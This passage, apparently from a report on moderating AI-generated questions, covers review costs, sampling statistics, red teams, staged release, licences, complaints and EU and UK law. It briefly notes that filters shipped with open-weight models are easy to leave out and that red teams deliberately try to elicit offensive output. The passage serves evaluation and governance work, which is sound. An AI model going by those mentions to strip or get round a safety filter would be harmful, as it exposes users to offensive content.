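Reading 3,500 questions is manageable. At 15 seconds each, it takes about 15 hours and costs about £220 at £15 an hour, the average rate Bakker and colleagues paid their participants. At the same speed and pay, reading the 10 million questions in the earlier app example would take nearly 42,000 hours and cost £625,000. If the app wrote that many every day, reading them all would take more than 5,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

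The app could send its reviewers only the questions that its classifier scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the threshold for blocking. With the error rates assumed earlier, there would be about 300,000 of these, including 700 offensive ones, and reading them all would cost about £19,000. But only about one in 429 would be offensive, and people who read hundreds of harmless questions in a row are likely to stop paying attention. The reviewers would also never see the 300 offensive questions that scored below 0.3.

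A newspaper is in a much better position. An editor could read 200 questions in 50 minutes, so the approval tool that Chakrabarty and colleagues sketched is practical. But the editor's workload may grow as generation gets cheaper. The Conversation's article on the poll describes a News Corp team of four that produced about 3,000 articles a week with AI in 2023. If each person worked 40 hours a week, the team had just over three minutes of staff time per article.

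Like classifiers, reviewers need to see the photo or article next to the question. Their own opinions can also affect their judgments. Hazen and colleagues warn that a reviewer may find "is corrupt" more or less offensive depending on whose name comes before it, and they recommend designing the task to remove or correct for such bias. One way is to hide the name, though a reviewer sometimes needs it to judge the question.

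Reviewing offensive content can harm the reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Those moderators saw graphic violence and abuse, which is far worse than most generated questions. How much offensive material reviewers see depends heavily on what the company sends them. If the base rate were 0.1%, someone who read 1,920 randomly chosen questions in a day would see about two offensive ones, compared with about 160 if they read only questions the app had blocked, about 8% of which are offensive.

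Reviewers from the groups that offensive questions target may recognise stereotypes that others miss, but they also have to read insults about their own group all day. A company can limit their hours and rotate the work. It can also automatically discard crude insults that score high for offensiveness, since these don't need human review.

### What a clean sample proves

If nobody can read every question, a company can read a random sample. Suppose that a share p of all questions is offensive. Each randomly chosen question is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

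(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

A clean sample of 100 questions therefore means the rate could still be as high as about 3%. The table applies the rule to an app that writes 10 million questions.

| Clean random sample | Highest plausible rate | Offensive questions this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
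| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Dialog Must Go On*, generated 3.6 million conversations about photos, each with ten questions and answers. They looked at about 100 and found nothing that violated their ethical standards. Even if those 100 were a random sample, the result is compatible with 3% of the conversations, or about 108,000, containing something offensive. They don't say how they chose the 100, so the upper limit could be higher than 3%.

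The researchers were also optimistic because the makers of their photo collection had already filtered out offensive material and replaced people's names with a neutral marker. These steps don't stop a model from guessing someone's job from their sex.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the checkers recognise every offensive question. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit is also an average for all users. If 1% of an app's photos show same-sex couples, a random sample of 3,000 questions includes only about 30 about those couples. Even if all 30 are harmless, up to about 10% of the app's questions about same-sex couples could be offensive. A developer who wants to know how the app treats a small group has to take a separate, larger sample of that group's photos.

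Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare kinds of offence, so search companies use red teams, who deliberately try to get bad output. Hazen and colleagues describe teams that probe for weaknesses the developers didn't know about, and Microsoft says its testers come from different regions and backgrounds. Because red teams choose difficult cases on purpose, their results don't show how often ordinary users will see something offensive, so developers need random sampling as well.

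Releasing a product in stages lets a company sample what real users see. Microsoft says it tries new Bing features on a small set of real users before releasing them to everyone. A company that did this with a question generator could read the first 3,000 questions, for example, and fix any problems. It would have to sample again after major changes to the model, because the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

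### Who can switch a safeguard off

Microsoft could withdraw its polls within days because it ran the service that wrote them. With a hosted service, the model stays on the company's computers and users receive only the output. The company can add a filter, change the instructions or shut the service down, as xAI did with Grok's public replies. It can also weaken a safeguard, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

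With open weights, each user has a separate copy. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and can't withdraw copies already downloaded. A filter supplied with the model is usually a separate program, so leaving it out takes little skill. But open weights also let a newspaper test exactly the model it will use, keep readers' data on its own computers and avoid surprise changes like those in Perspective's scores.

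Even well-meaning users have a reason to remove a filter, because it can slow the system down. Suwono and colleagues found that their in-car question writer took 2.27 seconds to write a question and another 3.92 seconds to filter it. They say developers can turn the filter off where speed matters. Removing this filter does not reduce protection against sexism or racism, because it only checks for engagement, but a developer who wants a faster system could remove an offence filter for the same reason.

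The case for doing so would be much weaker. Redrafting accounts for the 3.92 seconds, because the engagement filter rejects nearly two-thirds of drafts. An offence filter that rejected 1% of drafts would add only about 0.02 seconds of redrafting on average, plus its own running time, so a fast classifier could be practical even in a car.

### Licences, monitoring and complaints

A developer who publishes a model can use the licence to forbid certain uses. Meta's Llama licences, for example, include a policy against harassment and discrimination. Other licences contain no such rules. The human conversations that Kang and colleagues trained on come with a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which mainly requires users to credit the source.

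A company with lawyers and customers will probably follow a licence because it has something to lose. An anonymous troll can ignore it, and the developer may never find out. Contracts between known companies are easier to enforce. After the poll, the Guardian wanted assurances from Microsoft about AI next to its articles. A publisher that licenses its journalism could include rules about this in the contract from the start.

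Once a system is running, complaints can reveal problems that tests missed. Google and Microsoft both let people report suggestions. Moderators can then add the exact wording to a block list, which works immediately and keeps working if a later model writes the same thing, but doesn't catch rewordings. Hazen and colleagues point out that reports reflect who uses a service. If most users support one party, they will report insults about its politicians more often than insults about the other party's politicians. The researchers recommend retraining the filter on the form of the insult so that it protects everyone.

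Users of a question generator usually see only their own questions, so they won't notice or report that families of different races get different questions. The company has to look for such patterns in its own records.

Complaints also have to reach the right company. Readers of the Guardian story criticised the newspaper and the reporter, though neither controlled the poll. Bateson asked Microsoft to tell users whenever it adds AI-generated features to other publishers' journalism. A label with a report button would have directed readers' complaints to Microsoft, though it wouldn't have made the poll less distressing for the woman's family.

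### Legal duties in the EU and UK

No general law in the EU or UK bans an automatically generated question merely for being sexist or repeating a stereotype. Laws against inciting hatred apply to much more extreme material. Other laws in force in 2026 require some companies to manage risks, label AI output or deal with illegal content.

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google Search and X. They must assess and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks that their services and algorithms pose to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The assessment would have to cover a question generator built into such a service, even if its questions were legal, but a small photo app would not have to carry out an assessment.

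The EU's AI Act adds transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that has an editor approve each question could rely on that exception. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the models' weights.

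In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires search engines and services where users share content to act against illegal material, including material that stirs up racial hatred. The regulator Ofcom's code for search services recommends that large search engines let people report search suggestions that could lead to the most serious kinds of illegal content. The Act's duties on user content don't clearly cover questions from a platform's own generator, because the Act as passed in 2023 doesn't count a bot controlled by the platform as a user.

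Enforcement so far has concentrated on more serious material than stereotyped questions. In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it responds to user reports of suspected hate and terror content. The rules are still changing. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains draft amendments that went to the government on 16 November.

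Equality law may matter more for subtle cases. The UK's Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses to give customers a worse service because of their race, sex, sexual orientation or other protected characteristics. The developer of a photo app that wrote questions for every wedding except those of gay couples could face a claim under the Act, even if the developer had blocked the subject to avoid causing offence.
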